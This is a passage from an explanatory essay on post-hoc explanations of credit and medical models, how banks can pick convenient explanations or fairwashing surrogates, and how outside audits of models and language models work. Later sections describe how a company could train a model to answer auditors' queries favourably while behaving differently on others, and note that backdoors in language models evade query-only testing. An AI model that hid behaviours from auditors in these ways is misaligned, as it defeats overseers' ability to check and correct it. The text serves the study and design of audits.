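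They suggest several precautions, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds for the system's recommendation or record their own judgement before seeing it. Hospitals could also combine several explanations, and tell doctors how the developers designed the system and how reliable it has been. These precautions seem sensible, but the results are so mixed that a hospital would have to test each tool with its own staff. The defence also works better for radiologists, who can check against the scan, than for borrowers, who normally have only what the bank sends them.

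In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues identified a different problem. They found that explanation methods could produce reassuring results even for untrained models. If an explanation would look the same for any model, it reveals nothing about a particular one, however useful it seems.

### How much an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados, Bhattacharjee, Bordt and von Luxburg (2025) make this idea precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with a model class, the set of all models the bank could be using as far as the applicant knows. This class might contain every possible income cut-off, or every decision tree with at most three levels of questions.

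When the applicant learns the model's output for her application, she can discard every model in this set that would have given a different output. She can then discard every remaining model that doesn't fit the explanation she receives.

An explanation is trivial if the second round removes no candidates. "The model refused you because your score was below the threshold" is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial. A plausible reason that someone at the bank invented without looking at the model is also trivial, because it would fit every candidate equally well.

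An explanation isn't useful just because it rules out a few possible models. Some explanations report the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same score, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero for a particular applicant rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at her input values, and the remaining trees vary as much as before.

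Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by its Rademacher complexity. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, this is a measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. Choose some applicants at random and toss a coin for each, with heads meaning approval and tails refusal. Then look through the set for the model that best matches the tosses, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions. In symbols, the complexity of a set F on n applicants is

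R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, f(xᵢ) is the model's score for applicant i, and E is the average over random applicants and tosses. A set that can match any pattern of tosses places no restriction on what the model does. The explanation is informative if R is strictly lower after the second round than after the first.

### Ten applicants

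Ten applicants are numbered by income, from 1, the lowest, to 10, the highest. The bank's model refuses number 4, and the bank explains that it would have approved number 5.

Suppose first that number 4 knows the model is an income cut-off. The cut-off could fall in 11 places: below everyone, above everyone, or in one of the nine gaps between neighbours. Because the model refused her, she knows the cut-off is in one of the seven places above her. The explanation narrows this to the gap between her and number 5, so she now knows what the model would decide for all ten people.

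Now suppose the model could approve any combination of the ten applicants, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. Her refusal cuts these to 512, and the explanation cuts them to 256. Half of the remaining rules approve each of the other eight applicants, so she has learned nothing about how the model decides any of their cases.

The table adds the coin-toss measure, expressed as the average number of tosses out of ten that the best remaining rule matches.

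| What number 4 has learned | Income cut-offs left | Tosses matched | Arbitrary rules left | Tosses matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 11 | 7.1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| The model refused her | 7 | 6.5 | 512 | 9.5 |
| It would approve number 5 | 1 | 5 | 256 | 9 |

A single fixed rule matches five tosses on average by chance, so a set that leaves no choice of rule scores five. The arbitrary rules still match nine.

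This example illustrates the idea but is not the proof. With only ten applicants, number 5 is a tenth of the population, and the measure drops from 9.5 to 9, so the explanation counts as informative in the strict sense. The negative results mostly assume that inputs such as income vary continuously. The chance of drawing another applicant with exactly the figures in the explanation is then zero, and for a large enough model class the measure doesn't fall at all.

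### Which explanations fail for which models

The proofs cover several popular methods, including anchors. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and debt above £5,000", and the share of people satisfying that rule who get the same result as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a nearly straight line with tiny ripples | the function is linear, or its slope is limited and changes slowly |
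| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no failure proved) | the rule covers some share of the population, even for trees of any depth |
| Some record with the opposite outcome | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the score changes no faster than a known rate and the bank discloses the score at that record |
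| The nearest record with the opposite outcome | (no failure proved) | always, for the classes in the row above |

The last two rows both describe counterfactuals, but a guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one gives the applicant much more information. If the bank proves that number 6 is the nearest approved applicant by rank, then number 4 also knows that the model refuses numbers 3 and 5. Even if the model could follow any rule, this reduces the 1,024 candidate rules to 64. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search for a fairly close record and don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

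The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour far away from the applicant. Her SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of imaginary records that share at least one exact value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the coin-toss test into a separate compartment small enough to contain no record that shares a value with her. The tree can still have whatever average her SHAP values require, so it can match all the tosses without changing her explanation.

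A limit on depth prevents this. A tree with two levels of questions has at most four compartments. The refused applicant occupies one, which leaves three for matching coin tosses. If a counterfactual shows that another record gets the opposite outcome, that record needs a second compartment, and only two are left. The tree can then no longer match some patterns of tosses that it could match before.

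The table doesn't include LIME. The proofs concern the exact gradient, which LIME only approximates by sampling a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues expect similar results for methods that average over small neighbourhoods, but a LIME explanation that samples a large one might behave differently.

These results assume that the bank wants to help and calculates everything perfectly. They depend on what the applicant knows about the model, not on how complicated it is. A bank that uses an income cut-off but doesn't say so gives applicant number 4 the same uninformative counterfactual as a bank with a very complicated model. If the bank announces that it uses a cut-off, she can work out the whole model from that counterfactual.

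Every real decision tree has some maximum depth, so no bank uses a model from the unlimited class. If a bank disclosed that maximum, its explanations would count as informative. But under the definition, any drop in complexity makes an explanation informative, however small. For a tree with a million compartments, using up one more would hardly matter. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to later work, and they treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

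### Disclosures that make an explanation informative

The alternative to restricting the model class is to say more in the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same five authors and two new colleagues, takes this route. It gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She reckons that by raising her income to $55,000, she could save $5,000 a year and qualify at 34.

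Her plan works only if the advice still holds when she is two years older and earns more. She probably also assumes that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because it describes one imaginary applicant who is still 32 and earns $50,000.

The proposed remedy is an explanation card, which states how far the details can change before the advice stops being valid. One sample card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also do, provided she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision. Without the card, she might well have opened a checking account to look more creditworthy.

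Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if the bank also gives a region around it in which the model approves everyone. A region around the applicant also suffices if the model refuses everyone in it and the same change would get each of them approved. Without either region, the counterfactual is uninformative for complex models. The card has to report the region's size, because a region covering only a few pounds of income would meet the mathematical condition but wouldn't help anyone.

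SHAP values also become informative if they stay nearly constant across a region that contains some share of the population. Even then, people can misread them. In one of the paper's heart-disease examples, the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed. Yet the SHAP value for age rises with age among similar patients, which suggests that the model gives older people a higher risk. A plot for age alone doesn't show that the SHAP values of other inputs can change with age too. The card therefore also shows how much the prediction could change, so that a doctor who sees a very wide range knows not to draw conclusions from the plot.

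An explanation card can still be detached from the model, but a statement such as "the model approves everyone in this range" is a small, readable piece of the model that a reader can apply like a line of a published rule list. The cards may be hard to use, particularly for SHAP, and studies with real applicants or doctors have yet to be done.

The applicant also has to trust what the bank says about the region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers whether users or an outside auditor could check explanations by pooling the ones they receive and looking for inconsistencies. It derives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, and finds that the check is hard. According to the 2025 paper, pooling explanations that are each uninformative doesn't make them informative, however many there are.

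That paper also says it is hard to imagine that explanations without such additions could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act, while the follow-up suggests that cards might help companies comply. The theorem alone doesn't settle the legal question. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a single decision, and a court could accept an accurate one even if it revealed little about the model's other decisions.

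### What remains of the idealization reply

The theorem doesn't refute Fleisher's claim that people can learn from false descriptions, because it isn't about falsehood and applies even to true counterfactuals. It also changes the basis of Rudin's argument, because an explanation with no errors can still leave the applicant unable to say what the model would do with a slightly different application.

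It weakens the comparison with the gas law. The law is useful partly because physicists already know that small changes in temperature have small effects and that the law fails at high pressure. In the theorem's terms, they know that the model class is restricted and where the explanation holds. An applicant who has only a LIME or SHAP printout knows neither. She also can't apply Sullivan's test, because she can't find out whether the factors missing from the printout would have made a difference.

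Günther and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from explanations without such assurances. Suppose number 4 learns from an honest anchor that the model refuses 95% of people who earn less than £32,000 and owe more than £5,000. For trees of unlimited depth this counts as uninformative, because such a tree can make exceptions for any handful of people and still refuse 95% overall. But somebody who used the rule to predict the outcome for a random person in that group would be right 19 times out of 20.

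Fleisher's reply therefore still works for people who deal with many cases and can tolerate some errors, such as a developer looking for faults or a radiologist who checks each answer against the scan. They can benefit from a simplification that usually holds, if someone has measured how often. But the refused applicant has only one case. Even if the explanation holds in 95% of cases, she can't tell whether hers is an exception, or whether the model would still refuse her after she paid off her debt. To find out, she would need the bank to run its model on applications similar to hers and disclose how far its explanation holds.

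## Explanations supplied by the party being judged

A refused applicant depends on the bank to tell her how far its explanation holds, and the bank may not want her to know. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations can be useful when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing, but are of very little use otherwise.

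In a cooperative setting, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone benefits from finding out how the model works. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer, for example, wants to give doctors the most helpful explanations it can. In an adversarial setting, the parties have opposing interests. A rejected loan applicant might use an explanation to argue that the bank discriminated against her, so the bank has an incentive to give her one that she can't contest.

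A company also has more to lose from a poor explanation if it will deal with the recipient again. A doctor who uses the same software every day will probably notice if its explanations keep misleading her, and the company would then lose her trust. An applicant may get only one letter from the bank, so the bank risks little by sending a poor explanation.

Real settings are often partly cooperative and partly adversarial. A bank loses money when it refuses people who would have repaid, so it shares some of the applicant's interest in finding mistakes. Its engineers may use SHAP to look for faults in the model, and its lawyers may then put the same SHAP values in a refusal letter. The argument holds even if the bank is honest, as long as several defensible explanations fit the same refusal and the bank decides which one to send.

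### Many explanations for one refusal

Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can report the true reason for a complicated model's decision, because no single true reason exists. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are all reasonable ways to account for a score, and each answers a different question.

To illustrate this, they trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right 87% of the time. They then applied four explanation methods to its prediction for one person. According to a standard version of SHAP, age contributed strongly, but a method that ranks inputs using counterfactuals put capital gains first.

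Counterfactuals leave the explainer even more choice. In a set of German credit records with 20 details per applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person, all true of the model. A bank that didn't want to discuss postcodes could therefore choose one about income without lying.

The bank also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. Two models with similar accuracy (71% and 74%) on medical records of people with diabetes gave the same answer in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. For a typical applicant in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model of similar accuracy. An examiner would find it hard to argue that the bank should have used the other model.

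SHAP compares the applicant with a set of other people, and the bank can also choose that set. Suppose the model penalises the postcode where she and most other members of group B live. If the bank compares her only with other members of group B, postcode will explain very little, because most of them share it. If the bank compares her with all applicants, postcode may be the largest item in the explanation. Bordt and colleagues construct an artificial example with two groups in which this choice shifts almost all the responsibility from one input to another.

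Several of these experiments rely on a few printed cases, so they show that the bank has a choice but not how often that choice would change the main reason in a refusal letter. Some explanations are still better than others. A counterfactual is either true or false, and Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. The American rule on refusal notices forbids invented reasons, but it may not settle which of several scored factors a lender should name when SHAP and LIME rank them differently.

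### How often standard methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods more systematically, testing six of them across eight models and four datasets. One of the models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants, meaning that the inputs one method ranked high tended to be the ones the other ranked low.

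Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. When Krishna and colleagues compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of them in the same position. For images, LIME and a common version of SHAP agreed closely when both treated whole regions of a picture as inputs, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The correlation between two other methods, which rank individual pixels, was 0.001. The amount of disagreement depends a good deal on the data and on what counts as an input. Explanations of a lending formula with five inputs may disagree much less than explanations of a model with hundreds.

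Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements between explanations at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If practitioners with no reason to hide anything lack a principled way to choose, a judge will struggle to show that a bank chose wrongly.

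Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods don't really contradict each other, because they measure different things. But this doesn't help the applicant much, since the bank then gets to choose which question to answer.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control how much the methods disagree when training a model. That could be convenient for engineers, but an outsider who saw two methods agree would not know whether this was evidence that they were right or whether the developer had trained the model to make them agree.

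### How a surrogate can hide the approval gap

A bank has the same freedom when it publishes a surrogate for its whole model. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each group, and the model approves 60 in group A and 40 in group B. The bank publishes a simple formula with 90% fidelity, so the formula and the model disagree about 20 people. If all 20 are members of group B whom the model refused and the formula approves, the formula shows 60 approvals in each group, and the model's 20-point gap doesn't appear.

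The general limit is easy to work out. Let n people apply, half from each group, and let F be the surrogate's fidelity. The surrogate then disagrees with the model about (1 − F)n people. Each disagreement moves one person from refused to approved or the reverse, which changes that group's approval rate by 1 ÷ (n/2), or 2/n. If every disagreement pushes the gap in the same direction, the total error is

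(1 − F)n × 2/n = 2(1 − F)

At 99% fidelity, the surrogate's estimate of the gap can be off by at most 2 points. At 85%, roughly the best result in the tests Sullivan cites, it can be off by as much as 30 points.

A surrogate can misstate the approval rate of a small group by more than that of a large one. If group B makes up only 20 of the 200 applicants and the model approves 8 of them, or 40%, a surrogate can show 12 approvals, or 60%, by disagreeing with the model on just four applicants. Its overall fidelity would still be 98%. In general, the error can reach (1 − F)/p, where F is the overall fidelity and p is the smaller group's share of applicants, as long as the disagreements all fit within that group.

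These are worst cases, and a surrogate's errors could also cancel out. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that surrogates can closely match a model's answers and still appear considerably fairer than the model, a problem called fairwashing.

An auditor might respond by asking for the fidelity in each group. That would expose the first surrogate in this table, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two:

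| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 60 | 40 | 20 | | |
| All 20 errors are false approvals in B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 false refusals in A, 10 false approvals in B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 of each kind of error in each group | 60 | 40 | 20 | 90% | 90% |

The auditor should therefore ask, for each group, how many refusals the surrogate shows as approvals and how many approvals it shows as refusals. Better still, she should ask for the model's own decisions and each applicant's group, and calculate the gap herself.

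### Checking the explanation or checking the model

Bordt and colleagues make a similar point about explanations of single decisions. To check whether the bank's explanations reflect its model, an examiner has to be able to run the model on applications she chooses. She can then look for unequal treatment directly, for example by comparing approval rates on her own set of records. Because the bank has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal discrimination, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. Access to the source code would let her confirm that the bank had run LIME properly, but not that LIME was the right method.

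Applicants who can't run the model could pool their decisions and explanations to check them, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg explain why this usually fails. Checking an explanation requires records from enough people similar to the applicant, and the smaller the neighbourhood the explanation covers, the more records must be pooled to find them. In an example they construct with d inputs, a linear explanation for certain people either is wrong for at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than a billionth with 20 inputs. Checking may be easier with real data, and they think that anchors, for instance, can be checked in some cases when a model has few inputs.

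Still, Bordt and colleagues probably go too far in calling explanations useless to an examiner who can run the model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove that one honest counterfactual can settle whether a linear formula uses a particular input. If the bank supplies the nearest application, by straight-line distance, that would get the opposite result, it will differ from the original in those inputs that affect the score, and only those, so an unchanged postcode means the formula ignores postcode.

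Without the counterfactual, the auditor could compare pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision in one in 100 pairs, she would need to test about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

The shortcut requires the auditor to know what type of model the bank uses and to agree on the method with the bank beforehand. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure favours changing few details, so a counterfactual explanation might leave postcode unchanged even though it affected the decision. In the worst case, anchors may not reduce the number of queries, though Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors did. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the bank answers truthfully. An honest explanation can reduce the work an audit takes, but the auditor needs other evidence that it is honest.

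### Taking the choice away from the bank

A regulator could fix the explanation method in advance. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a bank could prove that it had followed the agreed method without revealing its model. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope and binds the bank to one set of model weights and explanation settings. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant verify that the explanation was calculated correctly on the committed model. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number used to select LIME's altered applications, so neither can pick convenient ones.

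For standard LIME and small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times are a poor guide to how long producing and checking a proof would take for a large model.

Such a system would stop a bank from swapping models or adjusting settings after it has seen an application. But the bank still chooses the model before it commits, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it could train a biased one whose explanations look innocent. The regulator would also need to choose a method without proof that it is correct. An arbitrary choice might be good enough, since it would stop the bank from choosing its own method for each applicant. Even then, a correctly calculated explanation can be inaccurate or, as Günther and colleagues proved, uninformative.

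An examiner could instead choose the explanation method and run it herself. The bank could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation, although it would still have chosen the model. She would need access that the bank may resist giving, and Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team could take more staff and computing power than she has. If the bank pays her, she may have interests of her own. If two reasonable methods gave different reasons for a refusal, she would have no better basis than the bank for telling the applicant which to believe.

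The bank could also report the whole range of faithful explanations. Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the range of approval gaps among surrogates of a given type and fidelity. The range was wider for US census data than for COMPAS data, which suggests that a faithful surrogate is a less reliable guide to fairness there. In the loan example, a surrogate with 90% fidelity could in principle show any gap from 0 to 40 points, though simple formulas fitted to real applications might cover a narrower range.

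A wide range would warn a regulator not to rely on any one surrogate, but anyone with the data to calculate it (the model's decisions and each applicant's group) can calculate the true gap directly. The range might be more useful to the refused applicant. If every reasonable method ranks income first, she has somewhat more reason to work on her income. If one ranks income first and another ranks postcode first, she learns that the bank could have given a different reason in its letter, but not what she should do before applying again. Somebody would also have to decide which methods count as reasonable, and the bank would have an interest in that decision too.

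## What an auditor can establish by testing a model from outside

An examiner can test the bank's model without relying on the bank's explanations by sending it applications and recording which ones it approves. Suppose she has the records of 2,000 people, 1,000 each from groups A and B, and submits 100 from each group, chosen at random. If the model approves 60 from group A and 40 from group B, she estimates the approval gap at 20 points. An estimate like this has about a 95% chance of being within 13 points of the true gap for all 2,000 people. Testing four times as many people would at least halve that margin.

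Her estimate describes only the model that answered her, though, and the bank may replace that model after she leaves.

### An estimate that survives a change of model

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, set two requirements for an audit of this kind. The estimate must be accurate, meaning within a chosen margin ε of the model's true gap. It must also be manipulation-proof. If the company later switches to another model that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked, the estimate must still be within ε of the new model's gap. In symbols,

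max over h in V of |gap(h) − estimate| ≤ ε

where V is the set of all models in the model class that agree with the answers so far.

The auditor can resubmit a test application at any time, so the bank has to keep giving the same answers to those she has already submitted. It can change its answers to all other applications, whether to raise profits or because it had prepared a presentable model for the audit. Resubmitting applications offers no protection if the bank can recognise them and answer them with a separate model, so she would also want to compare some answers with decisions that real applicants received.

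The auditor can choose her questions strategically instead of at random. Yan and Zhang describe an ideal procedure that assumes she will always get the least helpful answer that some model in the class could give. Before each question, she works out how many more questions she might need after each possible answer, and she asks the question for which the largest such number is smallest. She stops when the highest and lowest gaps among the models consistent with the answers so far are no more than 2ε apart, and reports the midpoint. No other deterministic procedure needs fewer questions in the worst case. The calculation is usually far too slow, so Yan and Zhang also offer a more practical version that makes some random choices.

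### A thousand people in each group

How much a careful choice of questions helps depends on the model class. Suppose first that the bank's model could follow any rule at all. The auditor's 200 answers settle the decisions for 100 people in each group, but the other 900 in each group could get any decision. Group A's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 96%, and group B's from 4% to 94%. The signed gap, A's rate minus B's, could be anywhere from −88 to +92 points. That 180-point range is 90% as wide as the 200-point range before the audit.

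Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that better questions wouldn't help her. If the model class contains every possible rule, the remaining range is

2 − q(A) − q(B)

where q(A) and q(B) are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about, and 2 stands for the full 200 points. In the example, this comes to 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. The formula doesn't depend on which people she chose or how the model answered. As with the ten applicants, one decision reveals nothing about the next when any rule is possible, so she can narrow the range only by asking about more people, and no strategy beats random sampling. An auditor who doesn't know what type of model the bank uses is in the same position, because she can't exclude any rule.

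Now suppose the model is a single income cut-off, the same for both groups, and no two people have the same income. The cut-off can fall in 2,001 places. The auditor asks about the person with the middle income, then about the middle person in the half where the cut-off must be, and so on. After seven questions, at most 15 people's decisions are still unknown, and they can change the gap by no more than 1.5 points. After 11 questions, she knows the decision for all 2,000 people.

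| Questions asked | Range of the gap if any rule is possible | Range of the gap if the model is a single cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 199.3 points | at most 1.5 points |
| 11 | 198.9 points | 0 |
| 200 | 180 points | 0 |
| 1,900 | 10 points | 0 |

If any rule is possible, she would have to ask about 1,900 of the 2,000 people to guarantee an estimate within 5 points.

These ranges are worst cases. To reach −88, the bank would have to refuse everyone in group A whom the auditor hadn't asked about and approve everyone in group B whom she hadn't asked about, which would be ruinous. The theorem limits what she can guarantee about a future model. Her ordinary estimate of 20 points, give or take 13, still holds as long as the bank doesn't change its model.

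### Capacity in real models

No real model class contains every rule, but some contain enough of them for the problem to remain. Godinot and colleagues analysed a toy model that memorises decisions for a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. With 1,000 people and room to memorise 500, the gap could still vary over about half of its full range even after an auditor asked the best possible 300 questions.

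The theorem also extends to models that can match any answers the auditor might collect and still perform well on everyone else, as many large models can. Without lying to the auditor, a company can train such a model to give the answers she hopes for on the people she asks about, and pursue its own aims with the rest.

Yan and Zhang had tried their method only on linear models and small datasets, so Godinot and colleagues ran a broader experiment, testing 500 settings across four types of model (linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and sums of many small trees). The data covered school exam results, COMPAS reoffending records and US incomes. For each setting, they measured the model's capacity with Rademacher complexity, the coin-toss measure Günther and colleagues use to judge explanations. They then simulated random audits of 10% of the people and calculated how much the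 gap could still change.

In all three datasets, the gap could move further as capacity rose. With the most flexible settings, it could move across almost the full 200 points for the exam and income data. The effect was milder for COMPAS, where no setting had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. In the two larger datasets, linear models and simple neural networks allowed very little manipulation, whatever their settings.

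An honest company would probably avoid the most flexible settings anyway. In the COMPAS and income data, the settings that predicted best on new cases were easy to audit, though the results were more mixed for the 395 exam records. But a company that wanted to evade an audit could choose the hardest setting to audit and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This matters most for the sums of small trees, which can be extremely flexible. Switching settings also loses little accuracy with a linear model, but when the dataset is large, the company would gain little from even the least auditable one.

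*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a related limit for the harder task of predicting how a model will compare people from several groups. Even if the owner never changes the model, the number of questions an auditor must ask in the worst case rises with the complexity of the model class.

### Why a built-in constraint helps the auditor

A restriction built into a model therefore makes an outside audit stronger, even if no applicant ever reads the model. A tree with a depth limit, or a formula with one cut-off for everyone, leaves the bank fewer models to switch to. Yan and Zhang point out that with random sampling, an estimate ten times as precise takes about 100 times as many questions. For some linear formulas with d inputs and well-behaved data, the number of questions needed to keep the error within ε grows only in proportion to d · log(1/ε),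 so each tenfold gain in precision adds roughly the same number of questions.

The auditor has to know that the model really is restricted to a cut-off, because eleven answers that fit a cut-off also fit an enormous number of other rules. She can test the bank's claim by asking the model about randomly chosen people. If the model departs from the cut-off for 3% of people, 100 questions have about a 95% chance of revealing it. To keep the bank from abandoning the cut-off later, she would also need a safeguard such as a published rule that applicants can check against the decisions they receive, or a cryptographic commitment like the one in ExpProof.

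The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions about a known list of people, so it doesn't apply directly to large language models. Auditing them is probably harder, though, because nobody can list all the texts a user might type, and nobody knows of a simple restriction on such a model that would let an auditor infer thousands of answers from eleven.

### What deeper access adds

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more access than queries alone or certificates that the company must produce. Stephen Casper and colleagues had already argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders who see only a model's answers can't audit it properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite that paper in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) for the finding that tests with only this access are unreliable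 at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Casper is also an author of the 2026 paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators who test whether a language model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this can reveal | What may stay hidden | Cost to the company |
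|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, the chain of thought, versions without refusal training or filters, and basic facts about training and safeguards | Obvious weaknesses, and abilities that ordinary prompting brings out | Backdoors, and abilities that the evaluator's prompts miss | Lowest, though an evaluator could misuse a version without refusals |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses, and further training on the evaluator's own data | More exact estimates, and abilities that appear only after further training | Much of the internal processing behind an answer | Clues to the model's size and design, and records of successful attacks that could leak |
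| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations, a detailed breakdown of its training data, and full internal test reports | Behaviours that queries miss, and faults in the company's own tests | Anything that current methods can't interpret | A risk that evaluators reconstruct parts of the model, and more staff time |

AL1 already gives an evaluator much more access than a customer has. If the ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, she can put the same request to the version without refusal training and find out whether it is able to help. But she still has to ask the right question, and a few weeks of prompting cover a tiny part of what users might type.

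At AL2 the auditor can see the model's probabilities, so she no longer has to ask the same question hundreds of times to estimate how often it gives a certain answer. In the loan case, this would be like seeing the applicant's score of 42 instead of only learning that the model refused her. The probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's dimensions, which the company may regard as a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of this risk by using confidentiality agreements and keeping the model on their own servers, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible.

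They describe AL3 as experimental. Its deepest form of model access is white-box access, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. They think more documents wouldn't make up for lacking this access, because a backdoor is very hard to find by querying a model, even with the full training data. Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

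The three levels come from published practice, research literature and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues don't measure how many more flaws evaluators find at each level, but researchers can test this in auditing games by planting a known flaw in a model.

An auditor with a copy of the bank model's weights could run all 2,000 records herself and calculate the gap exactly. She could also keep the copy and compare it later with the model in use. A copy of a language model would help her just as much with that comparison, but less with the calculation, because there is no complete list of inputs to run.

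### How an audit expires

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. An employer that rents a language model may be using a different model by then because the provider has changed it.

In *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026), Facchini tested how long such a result lasts. Facchini gave language models from five providers a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, and asked whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Each run covered each of 216 profiles 25 times. Facchini collected answers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

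The first round used four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Facchini sent it identical prompts and compared nine effects, such as the advantage for founders from elite universities. Taken together, the effects had changed (p = 0.005). The elite advantage fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared.

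None of the nine changes was significant on its own after Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the small number of founder names. The study therefore supports the claim that the overall pattern changed, but not a claim about any one group. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation, though a single repeat is limited evidence. Facchini didn't record which model the provider reported using in the first round, and can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted another one.

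A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even if nobody has changed the model. This is a problem for the manipulation-proof framework, which assumes that an auditor can catch a switch by repeating a question. A single repeated question would reveal a change in a cut-off, but the auditor needs thousands of calls and a statistical test to detect a change in a language model.

All four providers' newer models also produced a different pattern from the older ones, although three of these comparisons can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of a year passing. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and offered them about €30,000 more when it funded them. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but offered them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts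 offered to funded founders would have thought the advantage had shrunk.

The elite advantage appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch, so the old audits would have been right about its direction. Facchini is concerned that a regulator may rely on a number that no longer describes the model in use, but doesn't claim that favouring elite universities is unfair.

Facchini also read the published policies and contracts of six firms. The firms promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. No contract guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed this in a changelog, not in the model's responses. Facchini recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes,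 instead of at fixed intervals, and including a version record with every response.

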